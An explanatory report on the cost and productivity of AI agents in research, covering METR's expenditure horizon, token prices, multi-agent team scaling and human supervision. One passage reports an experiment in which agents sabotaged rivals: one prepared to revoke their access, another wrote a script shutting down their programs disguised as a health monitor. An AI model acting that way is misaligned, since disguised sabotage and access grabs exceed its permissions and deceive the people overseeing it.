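A lab with $10,000 to spend on a problem could spend it on AI agents or on a researcher's time. In July 2026, METR proposed a way to compare the two. The method adds up the cost of tokens, experiment compute and wages, then compares how much improvement agents and people achieve for the same money. Agents tend to do better on small budgets and people on large ones, because agents run out of useful ideas sooner. METR defines an agent's "expenditure horizon" as the budget at which people catch up.

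METR tried this on the NanoGPT speedrun, a public contest to train a small language model to a set standard as quickly as possible on eight Nvidia H100 chips. Contributors have cut the training time from about 45 minutes in May 2024 to under two minutes. Two of the most active contributors told METR they had spent about 142 hours on six improvements, worth 9.8% in total. METR also had an AI model estimate the effort behind every contribution, and scaled its estimates up because they were lower than the contributors' own. This gave around 16 hours for each 1% improvement. At $150 an hour, that comes to $2,400, which METR rounds to $2,500.

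This rough figure is probably too low. It leaves out most of the outside research contributors drew on, as well as the roughly 500 hours one of them spent over a year thinking and talking about ideas.

METR then gave six models up to $10,000 and up to five days each to improve on a record of 85.56 seconds from March 2026. GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4.1 seemed to make progress, but their gains disappeared when METR ran their solutions again. The other four had expenditure horizons between $600 and $3,300. Claude Opus 4.8 had the longest and finished with an improvement of about 1.5%. GPT-5.5 had a horizon of $2,300 and an improvement of about 1%. At METR's rate, $10,000 of human labour would have bought a 4% improvement.

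The contest's maintainer would have accepted about 70% of the two models' ideas, but he described most of the changes as "fiddling with knobs". He liked GPT-5.5's redesign of how the program loads data, which the model arrived at by measuring how long each training step took.

The horizons depend heavily on the estimate of human cost. If people could achieve a 1% improvement for $1,000, the horizon of Opus 4.8 would shrink to $120, and GPT-5.5 would overtake it at $160. If a 1% improvement cost $10,000 of labour, the horizons would be $14,400 for Opus 4.8 and $9,400 for GPT-5.5. A tenfold change in the assumed cost of human work changes the horizon of Opus 4.8 by a factor of 120.

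METR calls the agent results preliminary and lists other limits. The method measures agents working alone, but a researcher working with an agent might outperform either one alone. It works best on problems where progress is fairly steady and easy to score, which rules out a lot of research. Agents had already contributed to the March record, so fewer of the improvements that agents find easily may have remained. METR also doesn't know whether OpenAI or Anthropic had trained their models on this contest. Both companies have since released stronger models, so the horizons of today's agents are probably longer.

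A lab may do better to switch from agents to people before it reaches the horizon. Suppose an agent achieves a 1% improvement with its first $500 and then needs $5,000 for each further 1%, while people need $2,500 for each 1%. The agent's total improvement stays ahead until each has spent $4,500 and achieved 1.8%. But after the first $500, each dollar would achieve more if the lab spent it on people. By switching at that point, the lab gets its first 1% for $2,000 less than people would have charged. METR suggests this "cost saving" as a better measure of an agent's economic value, though it is harder to estimate.

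If agents' returns no longer fell faster than people's, the two curves would never cross and there would be no expenditure horizon. METR notes that if this happened throughout AI research, the field would count as automated by many definitions.

### What an agent costs in a year

The hourly cost of an agent depends on how much text it reads as well as how much it writes. For agentic coding, Epoch AI assumes 25 input tokens for every output token, with 80% of the input coming from the cache. OpenAI charges $0.40 per million cached tokens for GPT-6.2 Astra. On these assumptions, writing 1,000 tokens costs $0.04, reading 5,000 new ones costs another $0.04, and rereading 20,000 cached ones costs $0.008, for a total of $0.088 before any charge for storing text in the cache. An agent that writes 35 tokens per second produces 126,000 an hour, so it costs about $11 an hour to run.

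The table extends this to a year and adds a longer context with the same share of cached input. It also includes the minimum of $71 an hour implied by OpenAI's October usage figures, and METR's figure of $150 an hour for a researcher's wage.

| | Per hour | 2,000 hours a year | Round the clock |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agent with 25,000-token context | $11 | $22,000 | $97,000 |
| Agent with 128,000-token context | $36 | $72,000 | $315,000 |
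| OpenAI's agents, October 2026, at least | $71 | $143,000 | $624,000 |
| Junior researcher | $150 | $300,000 | |

Part of the gap between the second and third rows comes from price cuts. At the higher prices of GPT-6 Astra, the previous model, the agent in the second row would have cost about $51 an hour. Fast modes, longer contexts or less use of the cache could explain the rest.

All three agents cost less than half as much as the researcher for the same working hours, and the researcher's $300,000 is only METR's figure for a reasonable starting salary. A lab that runs its own model may also pay less than these prices. Epoch AI guesses that OpenAI's gross margin on its GPT models is about 50%.

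The table leaves out experiment compute, which made up 70–90% of the cost of most of METR's agent runs. If experiments were 80% of the total, the agent with the longer context would cost $360,000 for 2,000 hours, more than the junior researcher's salary. People run experiments too, but the two NanoGPT contributors each spent only about $3,000 to $4,000 on chips across all their records. METR thinks its agents ran many experiments inefficiently because they had constant access to 32 chips, so a lab could probably reduce this cost a lot.

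An hour of an agent's work also isn't equivalent to an hour of a researcher's, so the cost per finished task is often a more useful measure. In the first example above, reading and writing together cost about $3.40 per million tokens. If AISI's totals include the text that agents read, the 30 million tokens for its 20-hour exercise would cost about $100, while a person at $150 an hour would cost $3,000. Even if only one attempt in ten succeeded, the agents would cost about $1,000 per success, provided someone could cheaply tell which attempt had worked.

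### Cheaper tokens and longer tasks

Token prices fell during 2026. When Anthropic introduced Fable 5 in June, it charged $10 for a million input tokens and $50 for a million output tokens, under half of what its earlier Claude Mythos Preview had cost. By November, Fable 5.2 cost $8 and $40. OpenAI made the same cut between GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra, and lowered the price of cached input from $1.00 to $0.40. OpenAI's cuts reduced the cost of each 1,000 output tokens for the agent with the 25,000-token context by 27%, from $0.12 to $0.088.

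People have been giving agents longer tasks. Johnston and colleagues found that the share of individual Codex users who made at least one request for work that would take a person more than eight hours rose nearly tenfold in 2026. Under AISI's power law, moving from two-hour to three-hour tasks raises the tokens needed by 33–50%, which roughly cancels a 27% price cut. The lab then pays about as much per task as before but gets three hours of human work instead of two. Its cost per hour of work falls, but its total bill doesn't unless it also delegates fewer tasks.

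OpenAI's spending per researcher has risen steeply, and list prices may not keep falling. Epoch AI estimates that the world's capacity to produce tokens from a model of fixed size grows about 3.4-fold a year, while rough indicators of demand have grown about tenfold. These indicators mix large and small models, so they don't show exactly how short supply will be. If the gap persists, Epoch AI expects access to the most capable models to become more expensive and everyday users to move to smaller ones.

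A lab that owns its chips may also have to run fewer agents. If its chips produced 3.4 times as many tokens after a year, but each agent used tokens five times as fast, the lab could run about two-thirds as many agents as before.

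## What is gained by putting more agents on a problem

A lab that can afford 100 agents could give each a different problem, and each would contribute what it can achieve alone. If the lab puts all 100 on one problem, the gain depends on how well the work divides and how often the agents repeat one another's work or mistakes.

### How agents share out a task

The usual arrangement has one lead agent and several subagents. Anthropic's *How we built our multi-agent research system* describes a 2025 version that answers questions by searching the web and a user's documents. The lead agent reads the question, writes a plan and saves it so that the plan isn't lost if the system cuts off its context beyond 200,000 tokens. It then starts subagents, typically three to five, and gives each a topic. The subagents search at the same time, each with its own context, and send back condensed findings.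 The lead agent merges these and decides whether it needs another round of searching. Finally, a separate agent matches the claims in the answer to their sources.

Early versions of Anthropic's system delegated badly, and some started 50 subagents for a simple question. When the lead agent's instructions were as short as "research the semiconductor shortage", one subagent looked into the 2021 car-chip crisis while two others duplicated each other's searches on current supply chains. Anthropic improved this by having the lead agent give each subagent an objective and clear boundaries. It also added rules for how many agents to use: one for a simple fact, two to four for a comparison, and more than ten for complex research.

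On Anthropic's internal test, a team led by Claude Opus 4, with the smaller Claude Sonnet 4 as subagents, scored 90.2% higher than Opus 4 alone. One task was to find every board member of the information technology companies in the S&P 500. The team split this into separate searches and found the answers, while the single agent searched slowly, one step at a time, and failed.

The team also used far more tokens than the single agent. Anthropic's single agents use about 4 times as many tokens as a chat, and its multi-agent systems use about 15 times as many, or nearly four times as many as a single agent. On BrowseComp, a test of finding obscure information online, token use alone explained 80% of the variation in performance, so a single agent given four times as many tokens might have closed much of the gap with the team.

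Adding agents may also help less as single agents improve. Anthropic reported that Claude Opus 4.6, released in February 2026, scored 86.57% on BrowseComp with multiple agents and 83.73% with the best single-agent setup.

### Work that divides and work that doesn't

Research divides well when each agent can finish its part without knowing how the other parts turn out. In a parameter search, fifty agents can each train a small model with a different setting, and the lab keeps the best. Agents replicating ten published results can also work independently. *ENPIRE* (2026) applies the same idea to robots. Each agent has its own robot, tests its own hypothesis and copies useful changes from the others through shared code. Adding agent–robot pairs greatly shortened the time needed to find a reliable way to control the robot.

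When each experiment depends on the result of the one before, the work cannot be divided among agents. A project of ten such one-day experiments takes ten days whether one agent works on it or ten.

How well a project divides among agents can change from one week to the next. In *Building a C compiler with a team of parallel Claudes*, Nicholas Carlini describes how 16 agents at Anthropic wrote a compiler, a program that translates code into machine instructions. Over two weeks in early 2026, they produced 100,000 lines of code at a cost of just under $20,000. The team had no lead agent. An agent claimed a task by writing a small file to a shared folder, and if two agents claimed the same task, the software made the second one pick another.

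Running agents in parallel worked well while the compiler was failing hundreds of separate tests, because each agent could pick a different failure. Then the agents tried to compile Linux, which was effectively one giant task. All 16 hit the same bug, fixed it and overwrote one another's changes. Carlini solved this by compiling most of Linux with GCC, an established compiler, and only a random selection of files with the new one. A failure then pointed to a small group of files, so the agents could go back to fixing different bugs.

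A person had to find that way of dividing the work. Carlini also spent most of his effort on tests and other feedback, since agents will solve the wrong problem if the tests are wrong. The finished compiler could build Linux and passed 99% of most test suites, but its output was inefficient and new features often broke old ones. Chris Lattner, who created the LLVM compiler tools, likened it to "a competent textbook implementation" in a review quoted by Willison. The project had no run with fewer agents for comparison, so it doesn't show how much the lab gained from using 16.

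*Towards a Science of Scaling Agent Systems* (Kim, Gu and colleagues, 2025) compared single agents with four kinds of team. It tested nine models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic on six sets of tasks, for 260 combinations in all. In one kind of team the agents worked separately, and in the others they reported to a lead agent, debated as equals, or did both. Each team had the same tools, instructions and total compute budget as the single agent.

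On average, teams did 0.3% worse than single agents, but the results varied widely by task. On financial analysis, teams with a lead agent raised the success rate from 34.9% to 63.1%, a relative gain of 80.8%. One agent could read a company's filings while another read the news and a third looked at its operations. On a planning task set in Minecraft, every kind of team did worse, by 39% to 70%. A single agent could craft a wall by looking up the recipe, moving the materials and crafting it. A team assigned one agent to research the recipe and another to check an inventory that all the agents could already see, and it used up its budget on messages.

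Kim and colleagues also found that teams tended to stop helping once a single agent succeeded on more than about 45% of tasks. A strong agent leaves fewer failures for a team to fix, but the team still uses tokens on coordination. On a set of real software repairs, single agents averaged 52.2% and every type of team did slightly worse. This was the study's most robust statistical result.

The study's other numbers may not apply to large research projects. Each trial used an average of only 4,800 reasoning tokens, whereas AISI found that an hour-long task takes millions. A team sharing 4,800 tokens has barely enough to exchange messages, so the study probably overstates the burden of coordination on a week-long project.

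### A team or one agent with the same tokens

The most informative newer study, *Avalon-M1* (Zarov, Course and colleagues, 2026), gives both teams and single agents much more room to work. It aimed to train a model specifically for teamwork. One agent acts as chief executive and can hire up to eight specialists. All are copies of the same model with different roles and contexts. They share files and a message board, and can read one another's logs. In training, every agent received the same reward, based on the team's result, and a time limit encouraged them to work in parallel.

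The researchers then compared teams of different sizes with two alternatives. In one, a single agent had to keep working until it had written as many tokens as the eight-hire team. In the other, eight agents each attempted the whole task on its own, and the same model chose one of their answers.

| Test | One agent | Up to 2 hires | Up to 4 hires | Up to 8 hires | One agent, as many tokens as 8 hires | Eight separate attempts |
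|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Professional work (JobBench) | 21.4% | 30.3% | 34.2% | 37.0% | 33.0% | 25.2% |
| Mathematical proofs (IMO-ProofBench) | 23.8% | 43.7% | 45.2% | 39.0% | 38.8% | 34.8% |
| Hard searches (BrowseComp, internal version) | 19.3% | 29.3% | 28.7% | 28.0% | 20.7% | 35.8% |
| Software changes (SWE-Bench Pro) | 27.5% | 35.3% | 29.4% | 23.5% | 29.4% | 25.5% |
| Command-line tasks (Terminal-Bench) | 48.3% | 46.1% | 47.2% | 41.6% | 42.7% | 49.4% |

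Professional work kept improving as the team grew. Proofs improved with up to four hires, while results on both kinds of programming were worse with eight hires than with a single agent. On the 11 tests where the eight-hire team beat one agent, a single agent given as many tokens as the team achieved about four-fifths of the team's gain, so most of that gain came from the extra tokens rather than from teamwork.

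The team was much faster, though, reaching similar average scores in about a third of the time the single agent needed to write as many tokens. A proof took 48 minutes instead of 132. These times assume every agent writes 50 tokens per second, so they leave out delays from busy chips. A team can therefore match the speed-up of fast mode without paying double for each token, although its agents also have to read one another's messages.

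Not every model does better in a team. When the researchers put two other models into the same team software, each did worse than it did alone on 12 of 16 tests. They caution that this may be because the models were unfamiliar with the software.

### Repeated attempts

The simplest way to use several agents is to give all of them the whole task and keep the best answer. If each attempt succeeds with probability *p*, and the attempts are independent, the chance that at least one of *n* succeeds is

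1 − (1 − *p*)^*n*

If each independent attempt has a 10% chance of success, ten attempts have a 65% chance of at least one success (1 − 0.9^10 ≈ 0.65). Reaching 95% takes 29 attempts. The first attempt adds 10 percentage points, but the tenth adds fewer than four.

Attempts by the same model are rarely independent. If the model misreads an instruction the same way every time, all ten attempts fail together and the chance of success stays at 10%. Many cases fall in between. Suppose an agent has a 50% chance on a fifth of a lab's tasks and no chance on the rest. Its average is still 10%, but ten attempts raise that to only about 20%, and another hundred would add almost nothing. The lab has to run the same tasks several times to find out which case applies.

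A person or an automatic test must also recognise the successful attempt. Suppose a test accepts every correct answer and 5% of wrong ones. If 10% of attempts are correct, about 31% of the answers that pass are wrong. If only 1% of attempts are correct, about 83% are wrong. Repeated attempts are therefore riskiest on the hardest problems, unless the test rejects almost every wrong answer. Without an automatic test, a person has to read the answers, and ten attempts can mean ten times as much reading.

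In the search results in the table above, one agent succeeded 19.3% of the time. By the formula, eight independent attempts with perfect selection would succeed 82% of the time, but the actual score was 35.8%. Some searches were probably too hard for every copy, and the model must sometimes have picked a wrong answer over a right one. On software changes, choosing among eight attempts did slightly worse than making one.

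Extra attempts can lower the success rate when nothing selects among them. Kim and colleagues tested teams of agents that worked separately, with software that joined their outputs without comparing them. These teams averaged a 37.0% success rate, compared with 46.6% for single agents.

### The "stepping on toes" exponent

Economists face a similar question about human researchers, because people working at the same time may make the same discovery twice. The growth economist Charles Jones allowed for this in a 1995 model with the relationship

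output ∝ *N*^λ

where *N* is the number of researchers and λ (lambda), the "stepping on toes" exponent, is normally between 0 and 1. If λ is 1, 100 agents produce 100 times as much as one agent. If λ is 0.5, they produce only 10 times as much, because 100^0.5 = 10. The hundredth agent then adds about a twentieth of what the first one did, and the lab would need 400 agents to double the team's output. It also pays for all 100, so each unit of output costs ten times as much as it would from a single agent.

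Economic data give little guidance on the size of λ. In the standard model, technology improves in the long run at λ/β times the growth rate of the research workforce, where β measures how quickly new ideas become harder to find. If the workforce grows by 4% a year and technology improves by 1%, λ/β must be a quarter, but λ = 1 with β = 4 and λ = 0.5 with β = 2 fit equally well. The difference hardly matters for a workforce that grows steadily, but if a lab goes from 10 agents to 1,000 in a few months, its output first rises a hundredfold if λ = 1 and tenfold if λ = 0.5.

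In the Avalon study, a team of up to nine agents, including the chief executive, worked about three times as fast as one agent writing the same number of tokens. Since 9^0.5 = 3, this suggests a λ of roughly 0.5. The true value could be higher, because teams could leave positions empty.

Searching for bugs seems to scale much better. Anthropic's *Patterns and problems in emerging multiagent systems* (2026) covers several experiments on groups of Claude agents. In one, according to 冷眸's Chinese account, *你的AI可能“抱团”骗你？* (2026), 45 agents looked for bugs in 15 open-source projects. They shared a forum and could review one another's findings, and another agent judged whether each bug was real and new. The group found 266 bugs using about 27 million output tokens, while separate runs found 21 using about 6.5 million.

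The group of 45 agents found 13 times as many bugs as the separate runs with 4 times the tokens, but about half of those bugs were outside the core code that the separate runs were told to search. Within the core code, the two methods used about the same number of tokens per bug. The 45 agents apparently got in each other's way very little, which suggests that λ is close to 1 for this kind of search.

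The largest teams are harder to judge. According to Zarov and colleagues, OpenAI had around 10,000 agents running at once in the group that produced its final proof for the Navier–Stokes problem, a famous question about the equations of fluid flow. With λ at 0.5, 10,000 agents would produce the same output as 100 agents working without duplication. A smaller group might also have found the proof, but later.

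### Do copies add less than different people?

A team of agents usually consists of copies of one model, and researchers disagree about whether that makes λ lower than it is for people. Those who think it does argue that each new employee brings different training, ideas and habits, while each copy has the same blind spots. If five copies suggest research projects, the best suggestion won't be five times as good as one copy's. In a company staffed entirely by copies of one excellent engineer, every copy might make the same mistakes, and no one would be there to challenge them.

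Supporters of copying reply that a lab would give the copies different jobs rather than ask them all the same question, and that each copy could learn what its job required, as engineers do when they change fields. Copying also has an advantage over hiring, because the thousandth copy is as able as the first, while a lab hiring its thousandth researcher has probably already hired most of the best candidates.

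The evidence on adding agents is mixed. 冷眸 reports that agents built on the same model behaved much alike and often made the same key decisions. *Stateless Language Agents* (2026) describes four agents that shared notes while rewriting a software library. Two of them independently chose the same next step, and one then posted a note claiming that area to keep the others away. Within 13 minutes the pair had still built two features twice, and neither duplicate improved the best score. The notes recorded finished work well enough, but an agent learned of another's plans only if it reread the right note in time.

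*Fork-and-Flush* (Cai, Ziakas et al., 2026) found that separate runs of one agent on the same task often levelled off at very different scores. Each run kept proposing similar solutions and became stuck in what the paper calls an "idea basin". The remedy was to periodically split the agent into several copies that kept its files but started with an empty conversation, then continue from the best one.

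Across 13 research and engineering tasks, a method that clears the agent's conversation scored 66.0% higher than a single run and 44.4% higher than the best of several separate runs, all with the same compute. By those figures, the best of several runs beat a single run by only about 15%. Clearing the conversation apparently helped much more than repeating the attempt, so an agent's accumulated context may narrow its ideas at least as much as its model does.

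*Scaling Discovery Requires Forgetting* (2026) supports the same conclusion. On a programming-contest problem, four parallel agents beat one by 21%, but they improved by only 1.2% in the second half of their budget. On a task that involved training a small language model, four agents did no better than one.

Labs can also make copies differ by giving them different roles. In *AReaL-RSI* (2026), teams of agents tried to speed up programs that run on AI chips. In all seven comparisons, teams that shared findings and had specialised roles produced faster programs than teams that only shared findings. The programs took 1.3–33.9% less time to run, though some of the differences were tiny.

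Mixing different models to avoid shared blind spots hasn't worked especially well so far. Kim and colleagues tried 13 mixed teams on web research. Those with a lead agent scored 12.6 percentage points lower on average than teams made up entirely of the stronger model. Those without a lead agent gained 2 points, mostly because of their stronger members. The mixed teams often combined a strong model with a weaker one, so the results don't rule out a benefit from mixing equally good models.

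### When a larger team does worse

Several experiments found that extra agents can make the result worse, although any positive λ implies that each one adds at least a little. In the Avalon study, going from two hires to eight reduced the score on software changes from 35.3% to 23.5%. In the study's longest tests, which ran for up to 12 hours, teams with two or four hires finished slightly ahead of a single agent, while the eight-hire team finished slightly behind.

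*AutoScientists* (2026) tested teams of agents that run scientific experiments and found that the largest team was never the best. On one task, the two smallest teams beat the standard team of nine.

One reason is that communication grows faster than the team. Four agents have six possible pairs, but eight have 28. In Kim and colleagues' tests, reasoning turns rose with roughly the 1.7th power of the number of agents, so doubling the team more than tripled the turns. *When the Mythical Man-Month Meets Agentic Web Systems* (2026) tested teams of agents building web applications and found that tokens per agent were lowest with about eight agents. Beyond that, tokens per agent rose, so total token use grew faster than the team.

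Agents with conflicting instructions can sabotage one another. *Anthropic曝光多Agent隐患！放一起乱成一锅粥了* (一水, 2026) describes another Anthropic experiment, in which three agents each had to rewrite the same code in a different language. Claude Mythos prepared to revoke its rivals' access. Claude Opus 4.8 wrote a script that repeatedly shut down their programs, and disguised it as a system health monitor. Putting one agent in charge doesn't always help. In Anthropic's tests, an "AI CEO" could not coordinate tasks that depended on one another.

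*AutoScientists* recommends choosing the team size for each task. A lab should first work out how many experiments its chips can run at once, then use only as many agents as it needs to keep those chips busy. If the experiments all start to test variations of the same idea, the lab can add agents that analyse results and look for new directions.

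## How much human supervision agents need

A lab can start another hundred agents in minutes, but somebody has to tell them what to do, help when they get stuck and decide whether to use the results. The time this takes limits how many agents one researcher can usefully run.

### One task from request to acceptance

Suppose a researcher wants to know whether changing the order of the training data makes a small model better at arithmetic. She would need about three hours to write the code, start the training and compare the results, so she gives the job to an agent.

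She first has to specify which model to train, which arithmetic test to use, how many times to repeat the training and how much experiment compute the agent may spend. If she forgets to ask for repeats, the agent may report a difference that is due only to chance. Some tasks need very little instruction. The engineer who asked Claude to investigate crashing training jobs could be brief because anyone could see whether the jobs had stopped crashing. Anthropic finds that in engineering, its staff still set the goal but no longer need to specify the method.

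The researcher can do something else while the agent runs, so this stage mostly uses compute rather than her time. She has to intervene if the agent asks a question or makes a mistake, for example by replacing a missing arithmetic test with an easier one. She might correct this in two minutes if she notices at once, but if it happens at midnight, the agent may spend the rest of the night on useless work.

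Such interventions are common. In September 2026, OpenAI looked at tasks that would take a human four to eight hours and reported that over half of those its agents had completed successfully in the previous six months had involved at least one intervention. In *Science at the Frontier*, Liao, Shan and Chatterji (2026) analysed over half a million scientific messages to ChatGPT from 1,819 academic scientists and found that they asked for clarification, checking or revision after about a third of requests. They did so more often when a request called for more expertise than others for the same kind of task. These figures leave out any checking the scientists did without writing to ChatGPT.

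When the agent finishes, the researcher reviews its work. She has to check that the two sets of models differed only in the order of their data, and that the gap between their results is larger than the variation between repeated runs. If the code is unfamiliar, the review can take more time than she expected the agent to save.

Finally, she decides whether to accept the result. The decision takes seconds, but a mistake can do a lot of damage because colleagues may build on the result. On October 6, OpenAI released a collection of AI-generated mathematics. The Rundown AI reports that OpenAI withdrew three manuscripts the next day after a sign error undermined one argument and the work that depended on it. OpenAI revised fourteen others the same day.

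### How often agents finish without help

Unassisted success means that an agent finishes a delegated task correctly with no human intervention. OpenAI's estimates rose considerably between March and October 2026.

| Estimated time for a person | March 2026 | October 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Two to four hours | 23% | 46% |
| Four to eight hours | 13% | 35% |

The rate doubled for the shorter tasks and rose 2.7-fold for the longer ones, but agents still failed or needed help on more than half the tasks in each group.

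Part of the increase may come from researchers choosing different tasks to delegate, as OpenAI acknowledges. Suppose agents succeed at 40% of easy three-hour tasks and 6% of hard ones. If researchers delegate equal numbers of each, the overall rate is 23%. If they start keeping most of the hard ones for themselves, so that 80% of delegated tasks are easy, the rate rises to 33% without any improvement in the agents. However, OpenAI's September report found that researchers were delegating more high-level and long tasks. If tasks of a given length also became harder, the agents improved more than the figures show.

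The estimates also depend on an AI system's judgments of whether agents succeeded. For its September report, OpenAI left out tasks whose outcome was uncertain. These were probably less clearly defined tasks, which tend to require more supervision. OpenAI has since updated its method, so its September and November success rates aren't directly comparable.

How much supervision agents need depends heavily on the type of work. Between August 1 and October 18, according to EconoTimes, agents succeeded without help 79% of the time when monitoring training runs for problems, but only 25% of the time when writing inference and serving code, which delivers a model's output to users. Monitoring is probably easier because many problems show up as a sudden change in a measurement. Serving code has to be fast and correct, and some of its faults appear only under heavy use.

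Udinmwen overstates the second result by saying that agents failed 75% of complex inference coding tasks. The 75% includes any tasks that agents finished correctly after a person stepped in.

Agents look much more independent on public tests than on real work. METR's *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (2025) introduced a common measure, the 50% time horizon, which is how long people typically need for tasks that a model completes in half of its attempts. OpenAI's o3 had a horizon of about 110 minutes, and Anthropic reports that Claude Opus 4.6 reached 12 hours about a year later. Yet in October 2026, with newer models available, OpenAI's agents still completed just under 50% of real tasks of two to four hours.

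A likely reason is that a test task has to come with complete instructions and a way of scoring the answer. A researcher may assume the agent knows about the lab's code or last week's failed experiment. She may also change her mind halfway through, and if the classifier counts her new instruction as an intervention, the task no longer counts as an unassisted success, even if the agent made no mistake.

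Anthropic's figures are higher than OpenAI's, but they don't show that Claude needs less supervision than OpenAI's agents. In May 2026, Claude succeeded in 76% of coding sessions on the most open-ended tasks, up 50 percentage points in six months. A Claude model judged the sessions and counted one as successful if the agent clearly did what the user asked without needing corrections. This 76% isn't directly comparable with OpenAI's 35%, because a session may cover only part of a project, and because Anthropic sorts tasks by how open-ended they are, while OpenAI sorts them by how long they would take a person.

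### What a day of supervision produces

Suppose a researcher delegates tasks that would each take her three hours to do herself. If she spends one hour specifying and checking each task, she can handle eight in an eight-hour day. If agents succeed at 46% of them and she discards the failures, she gets 8 × 3 × 0.46, or about 11 hours of finished work. She could have done eight hours of work herself, so the agents have added about three hours. Someone judging by the agents' running time would expect a much larger gain, since the average OpenAI researcher's agents ran for about 46 hours a day in October.

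At the March rate of 23%, the same day would have produced only 5.5 hours of finished work, and she would have done better without agents. In general, delegation saves time when

unassisted success rate > supervision time ÷ time to do the task oneself

If a task would take a researcher three hours and supervising an agent on it takes one, delegation saves time only when agents succeed more than a third of the time. Agents were below this threshold in March and above it in October, so an improvement in reliability that looks gradual could have been enough for researchers to start saving time by delegating instead of losing it.

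The table repeats the calculation for six-hour tasks, using OpenAI's rates for the longer group.

| Task | Supervision per task | Finished work per day, March rate | Finished work per day, October rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Three hours | One hour | 5.5 hours | 11.0 hours |
| Six hours | One hour | 6.2 hours | 16.8 hours |
| Six hours | Two hours | 3.1 hours | 8.4 hours |

Delegating longer tasks is worthwhile only if they don't take more time to supervise. If a six-hour task takes no longer to specify and check than a three-hour one, delegating the six-hour task is clearly better, despite its lower success rate. If it takes twice as long to specify and check, the researcher gains almost nothing over doing the work herself. OpenAI hasn't published how much time its researchers spend supervising each task, although this matters as much here as the success rate.

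The researcher could also choose her tasks more carefully. If the success rates for each type of work held for three-hour tasks, she would get 19 hours of work from a day of delegating monitoring tasks, but only six from a day of delegating tasks that involve serving code.

Discarding every failure is usually wasteful, too. Suppose she spends half an hour helping with each task that would otherwise fail, and this rescues half of them. Each task then takes 1.27 hours of her time on average, so she handles 6.3 a day. Of these, 73% succeed, which gives her 13.8 hours of finished work. That is 72% more than she could do alone, and close to the 67% gain implied by the number of colleagues OpenAI's staff said they would trade for their agents. The match may be a coincidence, since the supervision times are invented, but it suggests that the survey answers are at least plausible.

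If the agents succeeded every time and she still spent an hour on each task, she would get 24 hours of work a day, three times what she could do by herself. To get more, she would have to delegate longer tasks or spend less of her time on each.

### Reviewing more code than people can read

At Anthropic, review has become a constraint because agents write code much faster than people can read it. Claude wrote more than 80% of the code the company added to its codebase in May 2026. In the second quarter, the typical engineer added eight times as much code per day as in 2024. If reviewers read every line at the same speed as before, someone who used to spend 45 minutes a day on review would need six hours.

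Anthropic calls human code review "a new bottleneck", but it gives no review times to show whether review is the slowest step in its work. It also warns that lines of code overstate how much more productive its engineers have become. Reviewers may still have to read the extra lines, even if they add little.

Anthropic now has an automated Claude reviewer check every proposed change for bugs and security flaws before it joins the codebase. The company tested the reviewer on old code and estimated that it would have stopped about one in three of the bugs that later caused incidents on claude.ai, its public chatbot site. Some very good engineers had missed those bugs, so catching a third of them is useful. But if the amount of code grew eightfold, with the same number of serious bugs per line, and the reviewer caught a third of them, more than five times as many bugs as before would still get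 through to the next check.

The reviewer could be less useful than this result suggests. Each false alarm takes an engineer's time, and Anthropic gives no figure for them. The test also used bugs in code that Anthropic attributes to its engineers. Claude may be worse at noticing mistakes in code written by another copy of Claude, because both may misunderstand the same thing.

Reviewers can save time by checking what an agent's code does rather than reading all of it. In April 2026, Claude made over 800 fixes that cut one class of errors by a factor of a thousand in Anthropic's API, the service through which customers' programs use its models. The engineer in charge estimated that the work would have taken a person four years. Nobody could carefully read four years of work in a few weeks. The large fall in errors is good evidence that the fixes worked, but weaker evidence that they caused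 no problems elsewhere.

A drawback of this approach is that people who don't write or read the code gradually stop understanding it. One Anthropic employee described days when everything breaks for no apparent reason and "I have no idea what I've been up to anymore". An engineer in that position can still see that a test has failed but may struggle to give the agent useful help. In the example above, such help rescued more than a quarter of the tasks.

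### Choosing the next step

Supervision also includes research judgment, such as deciding which experiment to run next and when to abandon an idea. To test Claude's research judgment, Anthropic found 129 moments in its researchers' sessions with Claude from early 2026 when the researcher had taken a detour that later proved unhelpful. It gave several Claude models the record up to each moment and asked what they would do next. Another Claude model, which could see how the session ended, judged whether the tested model or the researcher had made the better choice.

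Anthropic compared its models' suggestions with the researcher's next steps at moments chosen because the researcher could have done better. The judge preferred the suggestions of Claude Opus 4.5, Anthropic's best model in November 2025, 51% of the time, and those of Claude Mythos Preview 64% of the time in April 2026. At 127 other moments, when the researcher's next step was already strong, the judge preferred the models' suggestions only about 20% of the time.

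Researchers presumably make good choices more often than they take detours. If one moment in ten were a detour, and these rates applied to the rest, the model's suggestion would be better about 24% of the time. Detours would have to make up more than two-thirds of moments for its suggestion to be better half the time. A model like this could give a useful second opinion to a researcher who suspects she is stuck, but on these numbers she shouldn't let it choose every step. The rise from 51% to 64% in five months suggests this could change, though Anthropic doesn't report a similar trend for the moments when the researcher chose well.

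### Who has the ideas

For its November report, OpenAI interviewed its researchers about how they use AI. According to The Rundown AI, the researchers criticised the agents' research judgment and complained about "AI slop", a common term for AI output that looks finished but has little value. Slop is particularly tiresome to supervise because a reviewer may have to read most of a polished report before finding that it has no useful ideas.

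The interviewees credited people with the ideas they discussed behind GPT-6 Astra. For its successor, GPT-6.2 Astra, they said Codex had helped generate key insights about pretraining, the first stage, in which a model learns from a very large body of data. "Helped generate" could mean anything from proposing an idea to running the analysis that led a researcher to it. Agents spend a tiny share of their tokens on high-level planning, but we can't tell from this which they did, because an idea takes far fewer tokens than the code that tests it. Still, agents seem to have become more involved in producing ideas within one model generation, and one researcher had "no confidence" that people would keep their advantage.

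Liao and colleagues found a similar division of work among academic scientists. When exploring possible directions, they often asked ChatGPT to suggest what to investigate. Once they were developing a specific research question, they usually supplied the question or idea and asked ChatGPT to refine or evaluate it.

Researchers disagree about how long people will keep this role. Three of them discussed it with the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel (2026) in *AI researchers debate how close we are to recursive self-improvement*. *我们距离RSI还有多远*, a Chinese summary by 张, reports the view of John Schulman, the OpenAI co-founder who is now chief scientist of the AI company Thinking Machines. He thinks that even if AI does all the technical work, people will still have one last job, which is deciding what people want. His example was the teams that shape a model's behaviour after pretraining, which need many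 people because someone has to judge how the model should behave in countless situations.

Charlie O'Neill, who leads model training at the company Baseten, distinguished research with a measurable goal from research whose goal nobody can specify in advance. As an example of the second kind, he cited Alec Radford's decision at OpenAI to train models to predict the next token in large amounts of text, while the rival lab DeepMind was pursuing intelligence through games. An agent told to improve a game-playing system could have raised the system's score for years without ever trying text. O'Neill considers it an open question whether AI can make such a leap.

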